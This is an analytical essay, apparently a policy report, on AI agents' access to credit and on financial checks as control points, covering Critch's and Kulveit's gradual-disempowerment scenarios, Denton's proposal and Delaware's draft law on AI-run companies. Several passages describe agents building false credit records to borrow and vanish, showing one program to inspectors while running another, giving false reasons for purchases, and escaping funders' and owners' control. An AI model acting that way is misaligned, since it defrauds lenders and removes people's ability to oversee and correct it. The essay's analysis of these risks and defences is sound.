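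An agent could also use small loans to qualify for a larger one it doesn't intend to repay. Suppose a lender allows new agents $50 and raises the limit to $500 after five repayments. An agent could take out five one-week loans of $50 at 8% a year and repay them all, paying less than 40 cents in total interest, then borrow $500 and disappear. Permanently excluding agents that default would achieve little, because the owner can start again with a new wallet and a new copy of the agent.

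Clawrence has several defences against agents building a false credit record. An agent must wait six hours between loans and hold each one for at least an hour. Very small loans count for less, and an agent's credit score falls if it stops borrowing. To borrow as much as its collateral is worth, an agent needs at least five completed loans and 30 days of history. These rules make a false record slower and more expensive to build, but software can easily wait 30 days. Linking each agent to a person who has passed know-your-customer (KYC) checks would help more, because the lender could hold that person responsible for the debt.

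Evidence about conduct can also mislead. An agent could submit a careful program for inspection and run a different one later, or give a sensible explanation for a purchase it wants for another reason. Even honest reviews from other agents or their owners may contain little detail. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a review from a public register on the Base blockchain that gives a trading agent called Bob 72 points. The reviewer praises Bob for being open about its wallet and profits, but admits that Bob's short description makes it hard to evaluate.

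Even an entirely genuine repayment record would leave out the false safety claims.

### Writing a safety condition into the software

If someone wrote a safety condition, though, software could enforce it more consistently than a person. A loan officer might look at the kitchen shop's accounts once a year, whereas ClawCredit's system assesses each purchase before paying for it. A loan officer might also relax the standards when tired or for a friend, which software doesn't do. And a lender that pays for each transaction separately can stop before the next one, without having to recover a large sum it has already lent.

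Lenders already automate some conditions that go beyond repayment. *金融科技创新应用声明书* (微众银行, 2025), a declaration published on the website of China's central bank, describes WeBank's system for identifying environmentally friendly loans. The system compares the applicant's stated purpose for the loan with official policy standards and lists of certified products. It also uses company registrations, invoices and data on suppliers and customers to assess in real time how much of the firm's business is green. The bank planned to begin regular operation in November 2025. This is far from judging whether an AI agent is safe, but it shows that lenders can use software to collect a loan's stated purpose and check it against other evidence.

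The kitchen shop's lender could do something similar. Its software could compare the shop's safety claims with the manufacturer's certificates, and suspend the credit line if the agent leaves a complaint about an unsafe product unanswered for two weeks. Suspending credit would work better than raising the interest rate. The lender would have to charge about 11.2% to cover the $1,000 of harm as well as its own costs, but the extra interest would go to the lender, not to the misled customers.

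Such a rule would catch only the kinds of harm its writers anticipated. An agent might also learn to satisfy the rule without behaving any better. Software that answers in a second lets an applicant keep changing one detail and reapplying until it is approved, so the lender would have to limit repeated applications and have a person review unusual ones.

The lender also has little reason to adopt the rule. Every time the software turned down a loan like the kitchen shop's, the lender would give up an expected $368, and a competitor without the rule could make the loan instead.

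## Could agents come to finance themselves and one another?

A profitable AI agent could in principle pay for its own growth, and several such agents could lend to one another, so that none of them needed money from people. Today's agents are a long way from this, because most of the businesses researchers have let them run have lost money. If agents' businesses become profitable, banks and investors could lose their power over agents without anyone deciding that they should.

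### The argument for a gradual loss of control

The argument has five steps:

1. Funders can restrain an agent only while it needs their money, as Jensen argued about managers whose firms have plenty of cash.
2. A profitable agent can put its earnings back into the business and so need less outside money.
3. If it still needs a loan, another agent or a lending program can provide one.
4. Firms that wait for a person's approval lose business to firms that don't.
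5. People therefore lose influence over where money goes, although nobody chose that outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work, including deciding what to invest in, companies and governments can prosper while neglecting the public. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. The effects can also reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can press for laws that favour it.

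*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a more concrete scenario, which it calls a "production web". Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, then let it manage their staff, and companies that hold back fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. Banks run by people are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would have examined. Because the companies sell people cheap goods, harm is hard to prove in court. By the time people realise that the companies' goals threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

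In another version of the story, the banks automate themselves to keep up. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why, but the companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and stricter countries either relax their own rules or decline. Both versions end the same way because competition drives them, so fixing one model or closing one reckless company would leave the others under the same pressure.

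Critch's scenario illustrates two ways a bank could stop restraining agents, though Critch does not try to show that the scenario is likely. The agents could leave the bank, or the bank could stop using people to make decisions.

### How fast an agent's money could grow

If an agent starts with K(0) dollars, earns a return of g each month and reinvests all of it, then after t months it has

K(t) = K(0)(1 + g)^t

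Suppose the kitchen shop's agent starts with $5,000. The table shows what it would have at different monthly rates.

| Monthly result | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% profit, all reinvested | $15,700 | $49,200 |
| 10% profit, owner takes half | $9,000 | $16,100 |
| 5% loss | $2,700 | $1,500 |
| 10% loss | $1,400 | $400 |

If the shop's money grew 10% a month with no withdrawals, it would pass $20,000 after 15 months. The shop could then buy the stock it once needed a loan for, and the lender would have no say in how the agent behaves.

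The formula makes this look easier than it is, because some running costs are fixed however little money the agent has. Suppose the agent earns 10% a month on its money and pays $350 a month for model use, data and a server. With $3,500 it only breaks even, and with $3,000 it slowly runs out of money. If it starts with $5,000, it has about $18,300 after two years, instead of the $49,200 it would have without those costs. Fast growth also cannot last. A kitchen shop growing at 10% a month would turn $5,000 into more than $460 million in ten years, but it would run out of customers long before then.

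The newest evidence on agents' earnings comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which tests whether AI models can invent and run profitable businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three leading models each started five businesses on 30 November. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a Stripe account. People were not allowed to help. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

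GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business on average. One of the businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503.

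The cost of running the models can be an even bigger obstacle. In the experiment where an agent sent invoices to strangers, Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 running seven models for up to three days. That is about $400 per agent, and each agent started with only $300. If the agents had paid for their own models, they would probably have run out of money before the experiment ended.

Three days is too short to estimate a monthly return, since a new business has to advertise before customers arrive. Andon Market is a better guide because its results cover about five months. Its losses averaged just under 10% of its balance a month, probably including some set-up costs. The published evidence therefore supports a negative rate, closer to the table's last row than to its first. Losses may not last, since Anthropic's lunchroom shop largely overcame its own. Researchers may also miss the most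 successful agents, because someone whose agent earns 10% a month has good reason to keep it secret.

### Who owns the profits?

Even a profitable agent does not normally own what it earns. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that if AI does all the work, the income will go to the people who own the companies. Competition may push owners to stop checking an agent's decisions, but it doesn't push them to give the agent money. If AI systems did earn wages, people could quickly copy them, which might drive wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could tax whatever was left.

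Davidson therefore expects AI to concentrate wealth and power among a few people, and thinks it much less likely that everyone will lose power. Davidson's rough personal guess is that, where AI systems reliably do what their owners want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals. Even if the guess is right, it would be little comfort to most people, who might have no more influence over a few rich owners than over the agents themselves.

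If the kitchen shop's owner takes half of a 10% monthly profit, the owner receives about $11,100 over two years, and the company grows to only $16,100. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations for AI systems to run, notes that an owner could also take everything and close the company, but might rationally leave a successful AI a "salary" to spend on its own goals. An agent could acquire money this way without stealing it or losing its owner.

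In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) argues that owners will lose some money to agents in any case. Owners cannot tell exactly how much value each agent produces, so they can't claim all of it, and agents can invest what is left. If people lose 1% of their share of the economy to agents in each round of investment, they will have lost half of it after 69 rounds. That would take 69 years if each round lasted a year, but less than six if each lasted a month.

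The decline isn't inevitable, because the calculation assumes that no money flows back. If a government took 4% of the agents' holdings in each round and returned it to people, the agents' share would level off at 20%.

Millidge compares today's owners of capital to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but industrialists reinvested their profits in new kinds of business and overtook them. The comparison omits that industrialists had a legal right to keep their profits, whereas an agent's profits belong to its principal. Millidge concedes that there is little direct economic reason to build independent agents when obedient ones are available, and expects them to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from firms slowly allowing agents more autonomy.

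### Courts, customers and lending programs

Courts can enforce the rights of the owner and of injured customers. If an agent-run company refuses to pay a debt, a court can order its bank to hand over the money. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit warns economists not to take such protection for granted. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Kulveit says a property right is often just an entry in a database run by a state or company, and is worth something only if the state can see what is happening and has the power and the will to enforce the right. This is a serious concern about a future in which governments rely on AI to make decisions, but today's courts can still seize a small company's bank balance.

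Customers also limit agents, because most customers are people who can stop buying. Agents that trade only with one another can't increase the total number of dollars they hold. If one agent sells data to another for $5, the money only moves between them. The total rises only when someone outside the group buys something, invests or lends. Agents could still accumulate computers and factories, as the companies in the production web do, but that would take far more trade between agents than the small genuine purchases now made through x402.

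People can usually change the programs that lend, including the small agent credit services that already exist. A company can alter its credit software or stop supplying the money. Holders of Aave's token vote on changes to its rules. Some smart contracts can't be changed, but they lend tokens that people have deposited, so they have nothing to lend if the depositors withdraw them.

### Does competition remove human approval?

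Competition puts the most pressure on owners to drop approvals that take time and rarely change the result. If the kitchen shop's owner takes a day to approve each order, a rival whose agent buys immediately will get the best discounts. The owner could instead approve a weekly budget, which would let the shop's agent buy almost as quickly. So competition may remove most individual approvals while leaving the owner in charge of larger decisions.

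A survey that Gong cites suggests that financial firms were roughly at this point in 2024. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of the UK firms they surveyed used AI. Of the reported uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of the agents described here, so it is weak evidence about how firms use AI now.

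Critics of the production web have asked why a loyal automated chief executive would let things go so wrong, since it would presumably explain the problem to the company's board. Critch has answered that the board might already have told it to stop checking in, because meetings made the company slower than its rivals. Every board might want all the companies to slow down, but none would want to slow down alone. On this account, each agent does what its own board asked, and the failure comes from competition between the companies.

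Someone could break this deadlock by setting the same rule for every company. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only the effects that make matters worse and leaving out political conflict, organised opposition and the way people change their behaviour when they expect trouble. The ban on outside agents at four large US financial firms is a small example of such resistance, though the firms' motives were partly commercial. Jedlička's criticism gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance will succeed.

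Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to notice the problem and respond, possibly with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is already a partial reply to this, since people who have lost economic importance may also have lost the political influence they need to respond.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider whether people without valuable labour would lose political support. They note that developed countries already pay large sums to elderly, disabled and destitute people, whose labour is not considered very valuable, and see no law of nature preventing this from continuing. This is encouraging, but today's recipients live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who can strike or vote. Trammell and Ho also report the opposing view that people need control over machines and companies as well as income from them, and that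 they won't get this control by default.

### What if nobody is paying attention?

Most of these replies depend on someone using a power they have. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to voluntarily hand AI systems more and more power, even if the systems do what their users want. In Davidson's own attempt to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, people similarly come to accept AI systems spending some resources on their own preferences, and they prefer products that play down the risks.

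Suppose the kitchen shop's owner stops reading the agent's reports and leaves all the profit in the company. After two years of 10% growth, the company has needed no loan, and nobody has examined the agent. Automatically paying the owner half of each month's profit would help, but the agent could avoid the payment by spending the money on expansion before the month ended. Millidge notes that even attentive investors usually know much less about a company than its managers do, and that this gap would widen if AI ran the company faster than people could follow.

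An inattentive owner still keeps the legal right to the money. The owner can later notice the problem or sell the company to someone more careful, and if the owner dies, an heir can dismiss the agent. Customers can also sue the company whether or not the owner is watching. Inattention therefore delays the check rather than removing it, but the delay matters if the agent does harm in the meantime or moves money to a wallet whose key the owner doesn't have.

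Most of these remedies disappear when an agent has no owner. Nobody can easily exercise a right to its profits, and a customer may find no company to sue. A court could try to pursue whoever launched the agent, if that person is alive and identifiable. The remaining powers belong to outsiders. Customers can refuse to buy, a host can switch off the server, and an issuer can freeze stablecoins, but none of them has a duty to watch the agent's finances. An ownerless agent that earned 10% a month would therefore be the clearest case of an agent its funders couldn't control, but no published experiment has shown an agent earning at that rate without an owner's help.

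### How a failure could spread between agents

If agents began lending to one another on a large scale, they could rely less on banks, but one agent's failure could then make its lenders fail too.

Suppose five agents, A to E, form a chain in which each owes $4,000 to the next, and E owes $4,000 to a person who supplied the original money. A has $5,000 of stock. Each of the others has $1,000 of stock and the $4,000 it is owed. Each agent therefore has $1,000 left after its debts.

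If A's stock alone loses 60%, A can repay only $2,000. B loses its own $1,000 and repays $3,000. C loses its own $1,000 but can still repay in full, so the losses stop with C. If all five agents bought the same kind of stock, the result is much worse.

| Agent | Repays if only A's stock falls | Repays if everyone's stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| B | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| C | $4,000 | $2,800 |
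| D | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| E | $4,000 | $3,600 |

In the second case, every agent defaults and the person at the end of the chain loses $400. As with Diamond's bank, the danger is greater if the borrowers all run on the same model, but here the lenders also share the borrowers' weaknesses.

A shared model can also hide the problem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar agents make the same error, their agreement looks like confirmation. If agent C asks two other agents whether B is a safe borrower and all three run on the same model, C is in effect getting one opinion three times, but a person looking at the records would see three confident approvals.

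The agents' speed could make matters worse. If many of them automatically demand repayment when a borrower's credit score falls, one default could lower several scores and set off further demands within minutes. Borrowers would have to sell assets to repay, which would lower prices and weaken other borrowers who held the same assets. A sound agent could fail only because it had no time to sell its assets at a normal price.

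Gong argues that the risk to the financial system depends more on how agents are built and connected than on how intelligent they are. Agents are safer as a group if they use varied models, if one agent's action doesn't immediately trigger another's, if they don't all rely on the same few suppliers, and if supervisors can see what they are doing. A system with widely shared models and fast automatic lending would do badly on most of these measures. However, Gong's model is simplified, and no data have yet validated it. There is also no evidence of a real chain of defaults among agents, because the existing loans are too few and too small.

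### Who could stop it?

Several parties could interrupt a chain of defaults, though each option has drawbacks. The model's developer could correct the fault or suspend the model, but suspending it would also stop sound agents from paying their debts. Whoever controls a lending program could pause it, if its designers allowed that. A stablecoin issuer could freeze tokens, which would stop a thief from escaping with them but would not help a borrower who needed them to repay a loan. The agents' owners could agree to give one another more time, as ordinary creditors sometimes do, but they would have to find out who owed what to whom before the software finished selling assets.

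A central bank can lend to sound banks until a banking panic passes. No public institution has a similar duty to agents that borrow stablecoins. A large company or a rich individual might lend to them for profit, but the agents would then depend on a human funder again.

Xu proposes emergency kill switches, human jurisdiction over critical infrastructure and built-in limits on how much wealth anyone can accumulate. Xu would base this infrastructure on organisations whose members typically vote with blockchain tokens. The difficulty is that agents that hold tokens might be able to vote too, or owners might let agents vote for them. Anyone could also easily avoid a limit on each wallet by opening more wallets. The kill switch is more promising, provided that people control it and can tell within minutes when to use it.

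## Which financial checks could be kept on purpose as control points?

Several existing checks could become deliberate controls, but most would first have to be changed so that they depend on how the agent behaves. Identity checks, spending caps and human approval of large loans work best on agents with an owner. An ownerless agent mostly escapes them, though it may still depend on the companies that issue its stablecoins or rent it computers.

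### Denton's proposal

Denton argued for deliberate financial control of AI in a September 2025 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views, not Bank policy. Many proposals for governing AI focus on the computing power needed to train large models, because few firms supply it and governments can detect it, measure it and deny access to it. Denton argues that access to finance has similar advantages once a model is in use. Payments can be counted, and they pass through a small number of institutions that can monitor or refuse them.

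Financial access is also easy to restore. An authority could let agents use payment systems, withdraw that access if they misbehaved, and relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling", where "unhobbling" means making a finished model more capable, for example by giving it tools.

Denton imagines a two-tier financial system in which people keep their present freedom and agents face extra restrictions. The proposal draws on *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a study of systems outside an agent that shape how it deals with the world. The paper compares these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, whereas training an AI model is more like teaching someone to drive. Denton only lists the five measures, so the table adds an example of each and the closest match among the nine kinds of infrastructure in the paper.

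| Denton's measure | Example for the kitchen shop | Closest match in Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of wallets that agents control | The owner registers the agent's wallet before it can pay anyone | Identity binding and agent IDs |
| Management of software access | The bank gives the agent its own connection, which it can close without locking out the owner | Agent channels |
| Caps and purpose limits | The wallet can pay only kitchenware suppliers, up to $2,000 a week | Certification of what the agent may do |
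| Flagging of unusual activity | A first payment to a new overseas account waits for a person | Oversight layers and incident reporting |
| Powers prepared in advance to deny service | In an emergency, payment firms refuse the agent under a procedure they have already agreed | Oversight layers |

Chan and colleagues point out that oversight layers, which let a person step in, are useful even if few firms adopt them, while agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. One bank could therefore introduce caps and flags by itself, but a register needs many participants. Chan and colleagues also discuss ways to undo an agent's actions, which Denton's list omits.

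Denton's boldest claim is that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. Agents that could pay their running costs in stablecoins would be an exception, but Denton anticipates this objection and argues that enforcement can be imperfect as long as it creates enough obstacles. However, obstacles that discourage people may not discourage software. An agent can submit a thousand applications when a person might give up after three refusals, so a useful obstacle has to cost money or require a person to take part.

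### Five checks and who would run them

The table compares five checks that governments or firms could keep or strengthen on purpose.

| Check | Who would run it | Delegated agent | Agent-run company | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verified responsible person at account opening | Banks | The bank has already checked its principal | The company must name a person | Can't open an account, but may not need one |
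| Registration of agents that can pay | A public registry or approved private ones | Its principal registers it | The company registers it and names a person | Can't register, but can deal with anyone who doesn't ask |
| Spending caps with revocation | Banks, card networks and wallet providers | Works well | Works if the cap covers all the owner's companies | Works only if a firm controls its wallet |
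| Human approval of larger loans | Lenders | The principal answers the questions | The owner answers for the company | Has nobody to interview, but may borrow from a lending program |
| Freezing of stablecoins | Issuers, often at the request of police or courts | Rarely needed | Helps if money has left the bank | Works once someone reports the agent |

### Checks on the owner

Banks already have to identify a person behind each company. To make this a check on agents, they could also ask that person who can stop any agents the company uses, how, and during what hours, and ask again every year. The questions would take a few minutes and affect only customers who use agents. Requiring stricter proof of identity would be a worse way to tighten the check, because it would turn away honest people who lack the right documents.

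An owner could lie, a paid stand-in could answer as convincingly as a real owner, and the bank would still know little about what the agent does day to day. But a false answer would help injured customers show that the owner had been careless, and some owners would realize while answering that nobody could stop the agent on a weekend.

Registration would attach the agent's record to its owner. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities look up the driver's name without revealing it to passers-by. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from an August workshop of 25 specialists. A registry would give each agent an identifier that hides its principal's name. A supplier dealing with the kitchen shop could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask what the agent has authority to do. If the agent caused harm, the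 victim could go to court to learn who was responsible. Part of the technology already exists. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that link an agent to its human or corporate owner and leave a trail that investigators can follow.

Copies make registration difficult. Hadfield and colleagues note that agents can split, merge or multiply, and that a register has to cope with agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as 20 years. A registry also can't recognise an agent by its behaviour, which varies too much, as *AI Identity* explains. If the kitchen shop started 30 short-lived copies of its agent every day, it would have to register almost 11,000 a year. It would be simpler to register the shop's authority to make payments and require every copy to use it. An owner who lost that authority because of fraud couldn't get it back by starting a new copy.

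Hadfield and colleagues would begin with voluntary registration, which needs no new law, whereas Denton suggests making it mandatory. Under a voluntary scheme, an unregistered agent loses only the business of those who ask for registration. A mandatory scheme would cover more agents, but banks and shops would have to tell agents from people, so ordinary customers might have to keep proving that they were human.

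### Limits on spending and borrowing

Spending caps limit the damage an agent can do, but a cap on each account is easy to evade. With a limit of $2,000 a week per company, someone with 50 companies could let agents spend $100,000 a week. A bank can apply one cap to all 50 only if it knows who owns them, and it can't see accounts at other banks without a shared register. No reasonable cap would stop cheap misconduct, such as buying $200 worth of fake reviews.

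Caps also restrict legitimate business. A shop whose agent reaches its limit in the busiest week of December loses sales until the owner raises the limit. The owner should be able to raise it quickly, but only from a device the agent can't use, since the agent might otherwise approve its own request.

Requiring human approval for larger loans would give someone a chance to ask about harm that the lender's software doesn't measure. Suppose a loan officer costs $40 an hour and spends half an hour interviewing each applicant, which comes to $20 per loan. The lender in the earlier example expected to make 1.84%, which is $368 on a $20,000 loan, $92 on a $5,000 loan and $18.40 on a $1,000 loan, less than the interview would cost. With a threshold of around $5,000, the lender could still pay for the interviews, and most of the small automated loans that people without bank credit depend on would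 be exempt.

An agent could still borrow $2,000 from each of ten lenders, so lenders would have to tell each other how much each owner's agents owe. The rule would also not restrain agents that pay for their growth from their own earnings.

A more serious objection is that approval could become a formality. A reviewer who must clear 200 applications in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably learn to just press "approve". A lender could limit the number of cases per reviewer and make applicants wait when there are too many. It could also add invented applications with obvious warning signs. If a reviewer approved nine out of ten of these, the lender and its regulator would know that the approvals meant little. Reviewers might learn to recognise the tests, so somebody would have to keep changing them.

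How a lender pays its loan officers also matters. It can't easily reward them for preventing harm that it doesn't record, but it can stop rewarding them for the number of loans they approve.

The European Union already gives individuals a right to have a person review many purely automated decisions, including refusals of credit. That right protects applicants, who can invoke it when software turns them down. An approval rule for agents would protect other people from loans the applicant wants, so it can't depend on the applicant to ask for a review.

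### Freezing tokens and the power of a few firms

Of the five checks, freezing stablecoins is the most likely to stop an ownerless agent that already has money, if someone reports the agent and its tokens have an issuer. The harm to ordinary users comes mainly from mistaken freezes, like some of those after the Binance theft, which can lock up rent money that someone needs back within days.

Relying on such checks would also give more power to a few firms that can already cut customers off without a hearing, as WikiLeaks and the game developers found. Making Circle, Tether and the card networks responsible for controlling agents would give them another reason to cut customers off. The recent US fair-banking rules would do little to protect those customers, because they are aimed mainly at refusals on political grounds.

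One remedy is to let a firm act quickly on its own but require outside approval to extend the action. For example, an issuer might freeze a wallet for up to 72 hours and then need an order from a court or regulator to keep it frozen. The issuer would have to give the holder a reason and publish how many freezes it later reversed. Even a three-day freeze could make the kitchen shop miss its payroll, so customers whose wallets are wrongly frozen should also be able to claim compensation.

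The emergency powers that Denton proposes need similar limits. Payment firms and regulators should agree in advance who can use them and when they expire. They should also be able to block a single agent's credential without cutting off everyone else who uses the same provider.

### Identity checks at cloud providers

A bank can stop an agent's payments, but the agent may keep running. The company that rents out the computer it runs on can stop the agent itself, at least until someone starts another copy elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues suggest asking agents for additional information before they rent AI chips, as for opening a bank account. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal addressed cyberattacks and the training of powerful models, not agents that run businesses.

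Identity checks at cloud companies would help most with an ownerless agent that pays in stablecoins, because it can do without a bank but still needs a computer to run on. If every host required a verified person, the agent would need a willing human, a dishonest host or a stolen computer.

Identity checks by cloud companies would add less for the kitchen shop. Its agent probably uses a model that runs on servers the model's developer owns or rents. If the developer rents them, it is the cloud company's customer, and it would pass any identity check. Only the developer knows that one of its own customers runs a shop, so developers would have to check their customers too.

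The burden that identity checks place on other people depends on which customers must be checked. Students, charities and small firms rent $20 servers, and many have good reasons not to send a passport photograph to a hosting company. A government could limit the checks to customers who rent the specialised processors that large models need. But an agent that buys its answers from someone else's model can run on a $20 server, so the limited checks would work only if the model's seller also checked its customers.

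Cloud companies are also less able than banks to apply partial limits. A bank can let an agent spend $80 a week and can see where the money goes. A cloud company usually knows little about what its customers' programs do, and its main power is to switch them off. Cloud companies are therefore more useful in an emergency than for everyday supervision.

### Who has the authority?

Denton suggests that central banks could hold the emergency powers where an agent threatens financial stability, that consumer regulators could oversee the registration of wallets, and that industry standards could govern software access. A new authority could instead handle all three. Dividing the work would use existing expertise but leave gaps. An agent that lies to a few suppliers doesn't threaten financial stability, and suppliers aren't consumers, so the central bank and the consumer regulator might both have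 no reason to act.

Regulators can most easily give orders to firms they already supervise. In the United States, bank regulators could probably press banks to have a person review large loans to agent-run companies by arguing that such loans are new and risky. FinCEN could propose more questions at account opening if it could link them to financial crime. The GENIUS Act will require stablecoin issuers to obey lawful orders to freeze tokens.

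None of this gives anyone general power over AI agents. A rule for banks wouldn't bind a lending program like Clawloan, and no licensed firm controls a wallet if only the agent holds its key. A compulsory register, or an approval rule that covered every lender, would probably need new legislation. Banks can already add caps and extra questions through their own contracts.

### Delaware's draft law

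Delaware is considering a law under which a state committee, not only financial firms, would decide whether an agent may run a company. In July 2025 the governor signed a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft legislation, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). The resulting draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent manages. AICs could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state may suspend some of its rules.

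Each AIC would have exactly one **owner**, which the draft calls a member. During the trial, the member would have to be a company or other organisation formed in Delaware, because only an "entity" can apply and the draft defines that word to exclude individuals. The kitchen shop's owner would therefore need an ordinary Delaware company to own the AIC. An individual would act as the state's contact, but the draft doesn't make that person responsible for the AIC's debts.

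**Capital and cash.** The AIC's assets would have to exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or very safe short-term securities. Suppose the minimum is $10,000. If the owner has put $5,000 into the kitchen shop and the shop then borrows $20,000, it has $25,000 in assets but needs more than $30,000, so the owner must add more than $5,000.

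The draft defines cash as money, currency or an unrestricted balance in a deposit account. Stablecoins in a wallet probably wouldn't count, so most AICs would need a bank account and have to pass the bank's identity checks.

The owner would also have to add money whenever the AIC fell below the minimum, and creditors could enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty might let a customer with a $50,000 claim reach the owner's money. But another section protects owners from having to contribute to the AIC's debts merely because they own it, and the draft doesn't explain how this protection fits with the duty to add money. The protection would not cover an owner who used the AIC for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or who knowingly or carelessly let it do business outside its stated purpose.

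**Disclosure.** Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose who owns it, its registration number, when the trial ends and where to complain. It would also have to make clear that Delaware doesn't endorse it. A lender considering the $20,000 loan would therefore know from the start that software managed the borrower.

The draft also allows an AIC to test its business only with "counterparties", which it defines as entities. Taken literally, this would stop the kitchen shop from selling a chopping board to an individual. That restriction may be unintended, since the required disclosures to counterparties include where to take consumer protection complaints.

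**Shutting the agent down.** The applicant would have to describe its emergency measures and swear that it could terminate the agent, but the draft doesn't require a demonstration. The Secretary of State or a deputy could suspend the trial immediately and order the AIC dissolved. One permitted reason is that the AIC's conduct harms the state's residents. That could cover the fake reviews, which a bank or lender would have little reason to act on.

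**Admission.** Applicants would have to describe the AIC's risks to the public, including people who never deal with it. Lenders don't ordinarily ask about those risks. A committee of ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, would decide, and at least six would have to agree. The committee would normally have 30 days, so a surge in applications could make its review a formality.

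The state also has a financial interest in approving them. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, and Spotlight Delaware reports that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said a new type of company would greatly benefit the state's revenue. A rejected applicant couldn't appeal to a court, so the committee would have a good deal of power.

**Time limits.** The trial would last 30 months, and each AIC would have up to 24 months to complete its test. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

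Delaware's draft framework for autonomous agents bars an AIC only from "the business of banking as defined in § 126 of Title 8". PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes a broader ban, reporting that banking activities would be "excluded entirely". Section 126, part of Delaware's corporation law, covers taking deposits and issuing notes that circulate as money, and it does not treat lending as banking. An AIC could therefore have a bank account and borrow. It could probably also lend, even to other agents, if it had any licence it needed. Federal identity checks for bank accounts would still apply, because the committee can waive only Delaware's own rules, and only with the consent of the agency responsible.

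### Where the proposal stands

Nobody had introduced the draft by mid-November, but Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced next year. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that on 26 October James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programmes. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the owner's protection from liability seemed too generous and that its supporters hadn't adequately justified it. How generous it is depends partly on the minimum capital, which nobody has set, and on whether creditors could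 in practice make owners add money.

Quinn is also concerned that many records from the trial would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report, but it could take up to six months after the last test to do so. If an AIC cheated its suppliers in the first month, other businesses might not hear about it for years.

Supporters reply that agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that without a careful American legal framework, this activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership behind the proposal, and so has a commercial interest in it. But Hadfield and colleagues also warn that strict limits on payments could drive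 agents towards cryptocurrency.

The risk is real for an agent that sells software or data, because it can do so from anywhere. The kitchen shop can't move so easily, because its customers and stock are in the United States. Selling through a foreign bank wouldn't free it from the card networks' rules either, since those rules applied to the spam sellers' banks in several countries. So the threat of leaving is a good reason to keep checks quick and cheap for online services, but a weaker reason to drop them for businesses with local customers.

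Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents not to use cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to. This might keep some agents with well-meaning owners within the banking system. It would do less to stop a hostile owner, who could give the instruction or retrain a model with downloadable weights.

Delaware's proposal also has the opposite problem, because many owners may never apply. An agent can already run an ordinary limited liability company, with a person named on the bank's forms and no committee asking about risks to the public. The trial will attract owners who want clearer rules or an exemption from a state requirement. A reckless owner has little reason to join unless Delaware also stops agents from managing ordinary companies.

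### A $20,000 loan with one human decision

The table shows one way a lender could combine several of these checks for the kitchen shop's $20,000 loan. The lender's software does the routine work, and a loan officer decides whether to lend.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Verifies the company, its owner and the agent's registration; adds up what the owner's other agents owe | Nothing, unless the records conflict |
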